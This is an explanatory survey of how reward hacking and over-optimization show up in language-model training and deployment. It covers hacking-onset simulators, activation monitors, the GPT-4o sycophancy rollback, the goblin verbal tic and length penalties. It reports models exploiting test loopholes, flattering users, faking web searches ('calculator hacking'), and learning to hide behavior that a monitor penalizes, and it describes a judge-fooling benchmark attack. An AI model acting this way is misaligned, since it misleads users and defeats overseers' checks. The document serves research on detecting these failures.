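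The most natural predictor, how often the model already hacks before training, was unreliable. Some policies that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway point. The time also varied widely for the same starting policy, depending on the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per problem. It differed even between repeated runs with identical settings.

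The slope formula for reweighting shows why a starting rate isn't enough to predict how fast hacking will spread. In these experiments, code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing the real tests or using the loophole earned 3 more. Suppose 2% of responses hack, and all the code compiles. On a problem the model never solves honestly, the average reward is 0.56, so a hack beats the average by 2.94. On a problem it solves 80% of the time, the average is 2.96, so a hack beats it by only 0.54. Hacking would spread more than five times as fast on the hard problem, despite the same starting rate. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when easy problems came first, and they offer a similar explanation. The hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

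An easily measured behavioral statistic in a chat model probably has the same limitation. The share of flattering answers before training isn't enough to predict how soon most answers will be flattering, because that also depends on how much reward the other answers get.

To include these effects, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks behavior instead of a model's weights. For every training problem, it stores the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, each relative to any other outcome. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates them. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

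new shift = old shift + step size × (A × old shift + b)

where the shift is how far the log-odds have moved since the start. A makes existing changes grow or fade, and b adds new ones. Both depend on which behaviors were just rewarded and on which problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fitted A and b to real runs, then simulated new runs 100 times each to get a range of onset dates.

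In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model with one set of training settings. They then predicted when reward hacking would begin in the larger model under eight different settings, using only that model's behavior before training. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

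For comparison, Deng and colleagues predicted each median from five real runs with the same settings, which gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. A simulation can be more accurate than real runs because onset varies so much that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. One of the eight settings had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the halfway point and the researchers assigned the final step to such runs. Without that setting, the errors rise to 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs.

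The forecasts were good enough to guide the order of training problems. Deng and colleagues designed several orders and used the simulator to choose four. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orders, and the share of honest correct answers before it began was slightly higher.

The method's ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, almost as much as three runs of the larger model, and estimating the starting behavior took about a million sampled responses. That much compute makes sense for a team comparing many possible settings. To apply the method to a learned reward, a team would also need a way to sort chat answers into good ones and hacks at every step of several earlier runs. The simulator can handle other categories, such as padded or flattering answers, but nobody has reported how well it forecasts them.

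### Costlier signals from the evaluator and the model

Some other methods use more than the policy's text. Evaluator stress tests change a response in ways that shouldn't affect its score, then check whether the score changes. Leng and colleagues' reward model tests, which added confidence lines, worked in much this way. Such a test can reveal a weakness before a policy learns to exploit it, but only if the tester thinks of the right change. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, existing work on stress tests covers DPO and systems other than language models, but not training with rubrics.

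Other researchers look inside the reward model. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to compress each response into a small set of numbers, keeping only what helps predict people's preferences. They found that over-optimization came with many outliers in this compressed space. Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far the trained policy's responses have moved from the usual region. It is more informative than KL divergence in one respect, because it reflects only changes that matter to the reward model.

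The index requires a specially trained reward model, because the outliers didn't appear in the same way in an ordinary one. Miao and colleagues proposed using it to stop training early, and a detector of this type later outperformed a KL penalty in the Llama 2 trial. But the association doesn't show whether the outliers appear before the decline or alongside it.

Activation monitors measure the policy's internal state. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions from their activations at each token, and averaged its output over each response. They then tested it on models not used to train it, which were fine-tuned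 on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples.

The average signal generally rose with the share of hacking examples. The monitor's verdicts also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixtures. A monitor that responds when only 5% of the training examples involve hacking might be useful early in a run, when hacking is still rare.

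The study describes its signal as earlier than one based on outputs, meaning earlier within a response. The monitor can react while the model is still reasoning, before the user sees an answer. In Llama, the signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. Wilhelm and colleagues taught the models to hack by example and did not train them against a reward, so the study has no over-optimization curve from which to measure lead time in training steps.

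## What happened in deployed systems

Researchers can plant a flaw in a reward and measure when it comes to dominate a model's behavior, but developers of deployed systems often learn about a flaw from users. OpenAI has described two such cases in unusual detail. In April 2025 it released and quickly withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and from November 2025 several of its GPT-5 models mentioned goblins far too often. OpenAI published no gold score from either training process, so how early a warning came can only be measured against the release or the first complaints.

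### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one release candidate. The April candidate changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

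Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that thumbs ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had come out three days earlier and gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

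The candidate generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test math, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites employees who said that users were also more likely to return to this version every day.

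The A/B tests were probably a poor check on the new reward, because their metrics included thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on that metric whether or not its answers serve people well. *AlpacaFarm* had a similar problem when GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

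OpenAI's release process did not include a measure of the model's agreement with users that could have blocked the launch. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The safety evaluations that could stop a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against the testers' impressions, and it chose to rely on the numbers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) called that choice the biggest miss.

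The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that users noticed the flattery by the weekend. By Saturday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (flatters), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours.

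### Which count would have caught it

OpenAI has not published any behavioral counts for this GPT-4o update, so any claim about which statistic would have caught the problem is inference. The most obvious candidate, agreement with false beliefs, might have missed it if the test used only factual questions. Results from Claude 2's training suggest that flattery can increase without the model agreeing with more factual errors, and GPT-4o's faults were mostly not about facts. The updated model praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It also told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

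A better test would probably have asked for opinions on the user's own plans, some good and some clearly weak, and counted how often the model praised them. The weak plans matter most, but the good plans are needed to distinguish flattery from a generally warmer tone. Suppose three versions of a model praise plans at these rates.

| Version | Good plans praised | Weak plans praised | Difference |
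|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Warmer | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Flattering | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

Praise for weak plans rises in both new versions, but only the flattering one has become much worse at telling the user which plans are good. Counting words such as "brilliant" and "genius" could catch some of this praise, but it would miss the reply about the cereal cafe, so a judge model would be safer. A second set of prompts could describe a quarrel or a plan to quit a job that night, and the judge could count the answers that raise no reservations.

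The test would also have to cover the candidate model that combines all the training changes. Suppose the current model praises 30% of weak plans, and each of four changes adds 3 points. With 500 prompts, 3 points is about one standard error, so each change would look harmless on its own. If the effects add up, the combined model would praise 42%, a rise of about four standard errors.

The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. They also report that in March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Comparing the April update with only the previous release could therefore have understated how far the model had drifted. A developer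 can avoid this by keeping results from an older version that people were happy with.

Prompts written for a test may also leave out situations that come up in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI later developed to deal with this. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove details that identify the user, cut each off after a user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model then estimates how often each kind of misbehavior will occur after release.

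The tests covered GPT-5 models, not the GPT-4o update. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right in only 7. The size of a change was harder to predict. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

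A developer could also count the praise in the same replayed conversations, which takes little compute. In April 2025, this might not have warned OpenAI earlier than its testers, who had doubts before the release, but it would have given the company a number to compare with the A/B results. Still, a manager who saw that users preferred the new version might have interpreted more praise as a success.

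### Goblins

The habit OpenAI's models developed of mentioning goblins did much less damage, but the company's explanation of it is more useful to anyone considering word counts as a warning sign. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the investigation.

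The count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. A rare word can still be rare after a large percentage increase, and one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, because the habit becomes tiresome only when people see it repeatedly.

After the GPT-5.4 update in March 2026, users and employees noticed a larger increase. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation and quoted a warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". These are impressions from one person's chats, so they don't give a rate for ChatGPT as a whole.

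This time OpenAI broke the count down by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the rest of ChatGPT's. Such a concentration is easy to miss in an overall count. If every personality started at the same rate, mentions under Nerdy would have to increase 41-fold before the total doubled.

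Researchers then checked whether a reward was responsible. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This difference in scores is essentially the reward gap that Shapira and colleagues measured for agreement. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, so outsiders can't use the reweighting formula to calculate how fast the creature words should have spread.

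The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute rates could still differ greatly. For example, a threefold rise could be from 3% to 9% of responses with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it. Because the rise was measurable during training, a developer counting "goblin" at each checkpoint could probably have seen it before release, but OpenAI ran this count only after it suspected a cause.

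OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March and removed the reward behind the habit, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

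Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. They added an instruction never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

In both episodes, people noticed the problem before anyone consulted a relevant statistic. The GPT-4o update was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In the goblin case, OpenAI had a useful count in November but didn't trace the cause until months later, after a second round of complaints. That count was in a sense an early warning of GPT-5.4's much more noticeable habit, but nobody had decided beforehand how large a rise should lead to an investigation, and a 175% increase in a harmless word was easy to dismiss.

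### Two incidents without a control group

Both of these cases became public because monitoring had failed to stop them. If a developer sees praise jump in a candidate model and discards that candidate, users never encounter the problem and the company has little reason to write about it. Any such successes are missing from the record, so these cases don't show that people usually notice problems before monitoring detects them.

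The record also lacks praise counts from ordinary updates for comparison. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year or so but has not published counts for any of them. If praise had risen by similar amounts in updates that people were happy with, an alarm based on it would have been useless. Behavior can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one release and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. An alarm based on live traffic would need to allow for that variation.

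The explanations come mainly from OpenAI, the company whose product failed. Its two accounts of the GPT-4o update differ in emphasis, and employees who spoke to the New York Times remembered more discussion of sycophancy than the company described. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, a test that would have shown how much each one contributed.

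In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behavior sooner, even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behavior. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six incidents. Faster reports should give a company less time to polish its account, but the company still chooses which incidents to report.

Outsiders can check some of these claims. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, reports that Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, made its own plot of creature words in successive GPT models. Arena's traffic did not include OpenAI's instruction against goblins. Such a plot can confirm that a habit exists, but only OpenAI could examine the reward.

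### Choosing which word to watch

A text search for "goblin" takes almost no compute, but nobody would have listed the word as a warning sign before 2025. OpenAI counted it only because one researcher happened to notice it. The phrase "You're absolutely right!" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar history. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the usual sequence for such phrases, in which a user notices one, somebody files a bug report, and a website starts tracking it only after that.

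A developer can avoid guessing by comparing every word at two checkpoints. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and a program calculates the share of responses that contain each word:

share = responses containing the word / all responses

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting the responses that contain a recurring pattern instead of the pattern's total occurrences. This keeps a few strange outputs from dominating the result. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) reports that in tests by the firm Vals, one model used the same swear word 316 times in its working notes, but 241 of those uses came from two runaway runs out of 2,655. Only 50 runs, or 1.9%, contained the word.

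As with hedges, longer responses can raise the share, so the developer should also compare uses per 1,000 words or compare only responses of similar length.

The main statistical problem comes from tracking so many words at once. If a developer tracks 10,000 words and flags any rise that would happen by chance 5% of the time, they will flag about 500 words even if the model hasn't changed. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the developer can divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons (a Bonferroni correction), but then each word has to pass a much stricter test.

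The next table shows the effect on sample size, assuming that a word's frequency rises by 175%, from 0.1% to 0.275% of responses, and that the developer wants a 50% chance of detecting the rise.

| Comparisons | Rise needed, in standard errors | Responses needed from each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One word, chosen beforehand | 1.6 | About 3,300 |
| 10,000 words, one pair of checkpoints | 4.4 | About 24,000 |
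| 10,000 words, 30 pairs of checkpoints | 5.1 | About 32,000 |

Searching for a word without knowing it in advance takes about seven times as many responses as testing a known word. Repeating the search at 30 checkpoints raises the sample size needed by only another third, because the required number of standard errors grows slowly with the number of tests. A word ten times rarer would need about ten times as many responses, so the search works much better for common habits. Even the larger samples are practical for a company that already generates millions of responses in training.

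The harder problem at that scale is that most of the flagged changes will be real, and correcting for chance does not remove the harmless ones. Juzek and Ward's two Llama models, for example, differed on hundreds of words. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another, which helps because the largest rises in the first sample are partly luck. They also propose measuring the share of responses in which a reader judges the pattern unnecessary. OpenAI needed this kind of judgment for its list of creatures. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

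The developer can use the reward to narrow the list before anyone starts reading. For each word that has become more common, they can check whether responses containing it score higher than other responses to the same prompt, as OpenAI eventually did for goblins. Words that meet both conditions deserve attention first. Some will still be harmless, since a technical term that appears mainly in correct answers should also earn more reward.

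A search by single words could miss the sudden popularity of "You're absolutely right!" because "absolutely" and "right" are both common. A count of three-word sequences would be more likely to find it, but there are far more sequences than words, and most of them are rare. Grouping related words produces fewer, larger counts. "Goblin", "gremlin" and "ogre" might each be too rare to pass the strict test, while a count of all fantasy creatures could pass it easily. Automatic grouping by meaning could do this without anyone knowing the theme beforehand.

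The comparison also has to use the right prompts. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested several GPT-5 models with short, single questions, such as what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten attempts each. The post treated the results as evidence against a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a training reward. Ten attempts are also too few, because a word that appears in 1% of responses will be missing from all ten about 90% of the time. Replayed conversations, sorted by system prompt, would have been a better test.

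Another way around the problem is to search for unhappy users instead of unusual words. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used judge models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then work out what the model had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. Even without a list of faults to look for, the judges found a model that had asked for permission to continue in eight consecutive replies. This approach suits habits that annoy people, such as the goblins. It might have missed much of the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because the people in the A/B tests had liked the update.

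## What happens when the statistics are used to steer training

A statistic is useful only if developers act on it, but acting on it can make it less informative. Developers can monitor it, use it to choose between checkpoints or training settings, or subtract a penalty based on it from the reward. Each option optimizes the statistic more strongly than the one before.

### Watching, choosing and penalizing

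If a developer only plots mean response length, the plot doesn't affect which responses training reinforces. The reward may still push length up or down, but plotting length doesn't make it a more or less reliable warning.

Choosing between runs does apply pressure. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 runs over-optimize, and the alarm goes off in nine of those and in 18 of the 90 healthy runs. If the developer discards every run that triggers the alarm, 72 healthy runs and one bad one remain, so the share of bad runs falls from 10% to about 1.4%. The alarm would work just as well on a fresh set of 100 runs.

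Developers usually reuse the settings of runs that didn't trigger the alarm. If the settings fully determine how a run turns out, the only bad runs in the next round will be the kind the alarm misses. An alarm that caught 90% of bad runs in the first round would then catch none, even though nobody has trained a policy against it.

Developers also favor runs with a high proxy reward, which is best-of-n selection applied to runs instead of responses. Suppose that over-optimized runs always have a higher proxy reward than healthy ones, that one run in 10 over-optimizes, and that one in 100 does so without triggering the alarm. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring run that passes will pick an over-optimized one about 10% of the time with 10 runs and 63% of the time with 100. Without the alarm, the chances would be 65% and almost 100%, so the alarm still helps, but less as the number of runs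 grows.

Noise causes a milder version of the problem. If 20 checkpoints all refuse 4% of harmless requests and the developer tests each on a different 500 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.4% by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would correct this.

A penalty in the reward is much stronger because it affects every response the policy writes during training. In one of the chat experiments described below, training lasted 400 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt, so the penalty influenced the scores of about 400,000 responses. Penalizing what a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide the behavior instead of stopping it.

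### The padded answers with a length penalty

The invented prompt from the theory section shows how a length penalty can help and still remove the warning that length gave. In this version there is a fourth type of answer, which flatters the user without being longer than a good answer. The developer has noticed the padding and now subtracts half a point of reward for every 100 tokens beyond 200.

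| Type of answer | Starting share | Proxy reward | Reward after penalty | Gold score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Good | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 600 |
| Flattering | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1 | 200 |

Exponential reweighting then gives the following results.

| t | Gold score, no penalty | Mean length, no penalty | Gold score, penalty | Mean length, penalty | Flattering share, penalty |
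|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 170 | 0.27 | 170 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 197 | 0.46 | 180 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 249 | 0.55 | 190 | 11% |
| 3 | −0.03 | 324 | 0.41 | 197 | 25% |
| 4 | −0.46 | 399 | 0.08 | 199 | 45% |

The penalty almost eliminates padded answers, as the developer intended, and raises the gold score at every level of pressure above zero. But the policy still over-optimizes, now through flattery. Between t = 2 and t = 4, the gold score falls from 0.55 to 0.08 while mean length rises by only about nine tokens.

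Without the penalty, an alarm at 200 tokens would have gone off at about t = 1.1, shortly before the gold score peaked at 0.41. With the penalty, mean length approaches 200 but never reaches it, so the alarm never goes off. A developer who stopped the unpenalized run at the alarm would end up with a better policy than one who added the penalty and trained to t = 4. The penalty is worth having here only if something else shows when to stop. A count of flattering answers could do that, since it quadruples by t = 1 and the gold score peaks just before t = 2.

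### Why a penalty moves other statistics

The slope formula shows how a penalty on one statistic affects the rest. If the developer subtracts c × g from the reward r, then as optimization pressure rises

slope of the average of g = Covₜ(g, r) − c × Varₜ(g)

Setting c to Covₜ(g, r) / Varₜ(g) would keep g level for the moment. The right value changes as the policy changes, so a fixed penalty will be too strong at some points and too weak at others. For any other statistic h,

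slope of the average of h = Covₜ(h, r) − c × Covₜ(h, g)

A length penalty therefore makes features that tend to come with long answers, such as hedges, less common, and those that tend to come with short answers, such as flat assertions, more common. The gold score follows the same formula, so the penalty lowers it where longer answers are better.

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a public reward model. The runs subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which is good evidence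 that the penalty caused the shift, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

A developer who tracked only length would have counted this as a success. A developer who tested the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, which is the usual way to evaluate such corrections, might have done the same. In the four-type example, the length penalty raises the reward's accuracy from 91% to 94% on pairs of starting-policy answers with different gold scores, counting ties in the reward as half right. The developer could not tell from this improvement that flattering answers will make up almost half the output at t = 4.

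The paper proves more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem to another feature or lowered true quality, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. Measuring true quality and several other features on the trained policy's own responses can separate these cases. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to do so. They recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting policies and reporting how length, confidence and sycophancy change.

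Statistics that take little compute can show such changes, since developers already calculate them on the policy's own responses, but they can't replace the measure of true quality.

### Length penalties in practice

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of length control in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models on the Reddit summaries with DPO and related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Without length control, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as it does with a separate reward model.

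The researchers then added a length correction to the training objective of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the win rates at each KL distance, but the model still over-optimized, perhaps more than before. At small KL distances it did worse than the standard version, although its length-adjusted win rates were higher.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a response's length predicted the change in its probability during training. Length was most predictive in the smallest model and under tight KL limits. If that holds more widely, length is a less informative signal for larger models and for the loose KL limits under which over-optimization is worse.

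More recent results are better. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplied the reward by a factor that depends on length instead of subtracting a penalty:

new reward = r × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

Here r is between 0 and 1, the average is over the responses to the same prompt, and α sets the strength. With a subtracted penalty, cutting 100 tokens raises the reward equally for a useless answer and an excellent one, so a policy can raise its reward just by writing very little. With multiplication, the same cut raises the reward nine times as much for an answer with r = 0.9 as for one with r = 0.1. In their tests, subtracted penalties of every strength shortened responses quickly and lowered the original reward.

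They chose α with a rule meant to protect good answers. In a short trial at the start of training, they looked for the largest α at which an answer with the top reward and average length would almost always score at least as well as the group's average. For chat this was only about 0.001. Such a small value can still matter because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which magnifies small differences when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

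The table gives the results for two Qwen3 models. Both benchmarks use a model as judge, and only AlpacaEval corrects for length.

| Model | Mean tokens, Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard score | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 1,139 | 66.6 | 40.1 |
| 4B, standard training | 2,374 | 85.8 | 33.9 |
| 4B, rescaled reward | 1,377 | 85.9 | 44.1 |
| 8B, before training | 1,171 | 77.2 | 50.2 |
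| 8B, standard training | 2,343 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| 8B, rescaled reward | 1,178 | 92.8 | 55.8 |

The larger model's Arena-Hard score rose by almost 16 points with the rescaled reward, while its answers stayed the same length. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain that gain, although a preference for some other feature of style could. In the smaller model's standard run, answers doubled in length, one benchmark score rose by 19 points and the other fell by six, so whether a length alarm would have been correct depends heavily on the judge.

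After rescaling, mean length has little value as a warning. It rose and then fell during training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were seven tokens longer at the end than at the start, although the model had changed a great deal. Mean length could have looked much the same if the model had learned to flatter users. Li and colleagues don't report agreement with the user, hedging or stated confidence, so they could have missed side effects like those in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which used the same reward model.

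Some fixes remove the cause of a symptom without constraining the statistic that tracks it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes runs in which median length keeps climbing after accuracy has leveled off, typically between steps 100 and 200. Its main remedy is to average the training loss in a way that stops rewarding extra tokens. If length rises again after that, the rise probably has a different cause and is worth investigating. The guide also recommends a hard cap on length as a backstop, but the cap hides any growth beyond it. OpenAI used both kinds of fix for mentions of goblins when it removed the reward that favored them and told Codex not to mention goblins.

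### Correcting for length in rewards and benchmarks

The length penalties and filters that Singhal and colleagues tried had mixed results, so later researchers tried to remove length from the reward model itself. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs that add up to the usual score. Extra terms in the loss push one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output, which is supposed to represent quality.

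The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. The new policies also did better than policies trained with an ordinary length penalty when the researchers compared answers of similar length. GPT-4 did most of the judging, but eight college students also preferred the new policies' answers in a small test.

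The new reward model still favored longer answers more often than people did, despite the correlation near zero. When people preferred the shorter answer of a pair, it agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. When they preferred the longer answer, it agreed 82.4% of the time. It therefore favored the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people.

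*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods like this generally deal with a single bias, which the developer must identify first. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that edit a finished reward model. In the four-type example, removing length from the reward would do nothing about the flattering answers.

Benchmarks have the same problem, since developers use them to choose between models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts whether a GPT-4 judge will prefer a model's answer to a reference answer. The regression has terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

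The correction made GPT-4 Turbo's win rate depend much less on whether the researchers told it to be concise or detailed. The uncorrected rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the corrected rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although an increase of that size could plausibly be due to chance. The correction is therefore useful for comparing models whose developers are not trying to beat it.

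The statistics are less reliable as warnings when they are used to steer training. Dubois and colleagues foresaw that a developer could cut off the answers a model handles badly, so that the length-correcting regression attributes the poor results to short length instead of the model. They adjusted the regression to prevent this. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) later showed that one model's corrected win rate could vary between 23% and 29% just from requesting different lengths.

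In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text in reply to all 805 instructions. The text answered none of them, but it imitated the format of the judge's own prompt and caused the judge to misidentify the texts it was supposed to compare. Its length-corrected win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The text was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9%. This was a deliberate attack on a 2023 GPT-4 judge, not something a policy learned in training, but it shows that a benchmark can control for length and still give a high score to text that people would reject immediately.

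### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues make the best theoretical case for steering with a statistic. They look for the smallest change to ordinary training that stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing, rather than choosing a penalty by trial and error. Of the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that unrestricted training would produce.

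There is exactly one such policy for each prompt, and training can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response. Using the earlier notation, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(t × r) among agreeing and correcting responses from the starting policy,

λ = (1/t) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

The share of agreeing responses grows only when m₁ is larger than m₀. Subtracting λ multiplies m₁ by exp(−t × λ), which makes the two averages equal, so the share stays at its starting value. Within each group, responses keep the relative frequencies that ordinary training would have given them, so the policy still learns which corrections are better than others.

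In the four-type example, a second penalty on flattering answers can be added to the length penalty. Its λ is 1.27 at t = 2 and 1.10 at t = 4, and flattery stays at 1% of responses. The gold score is 0.73 at t = 2 and 0.94 at t = 4, compared with 0.55 and 0.08 with the length penalty alone. Steering can work very well when the developer has named every flaw that matters and can detect each one.

The guarantee holds only if training reaches the ideal policy exactly, the developer knows which prompts contain a false belief, and every response counts as either agreeing or not. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps only average agreement steady, so agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

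The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse that belief by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. If the detector missed half of the flattering answers in the example because they were too subtle, it would still flag 0.5% of responses at t = 4, the same as at the start. The true rate of flattery would be about 29%.

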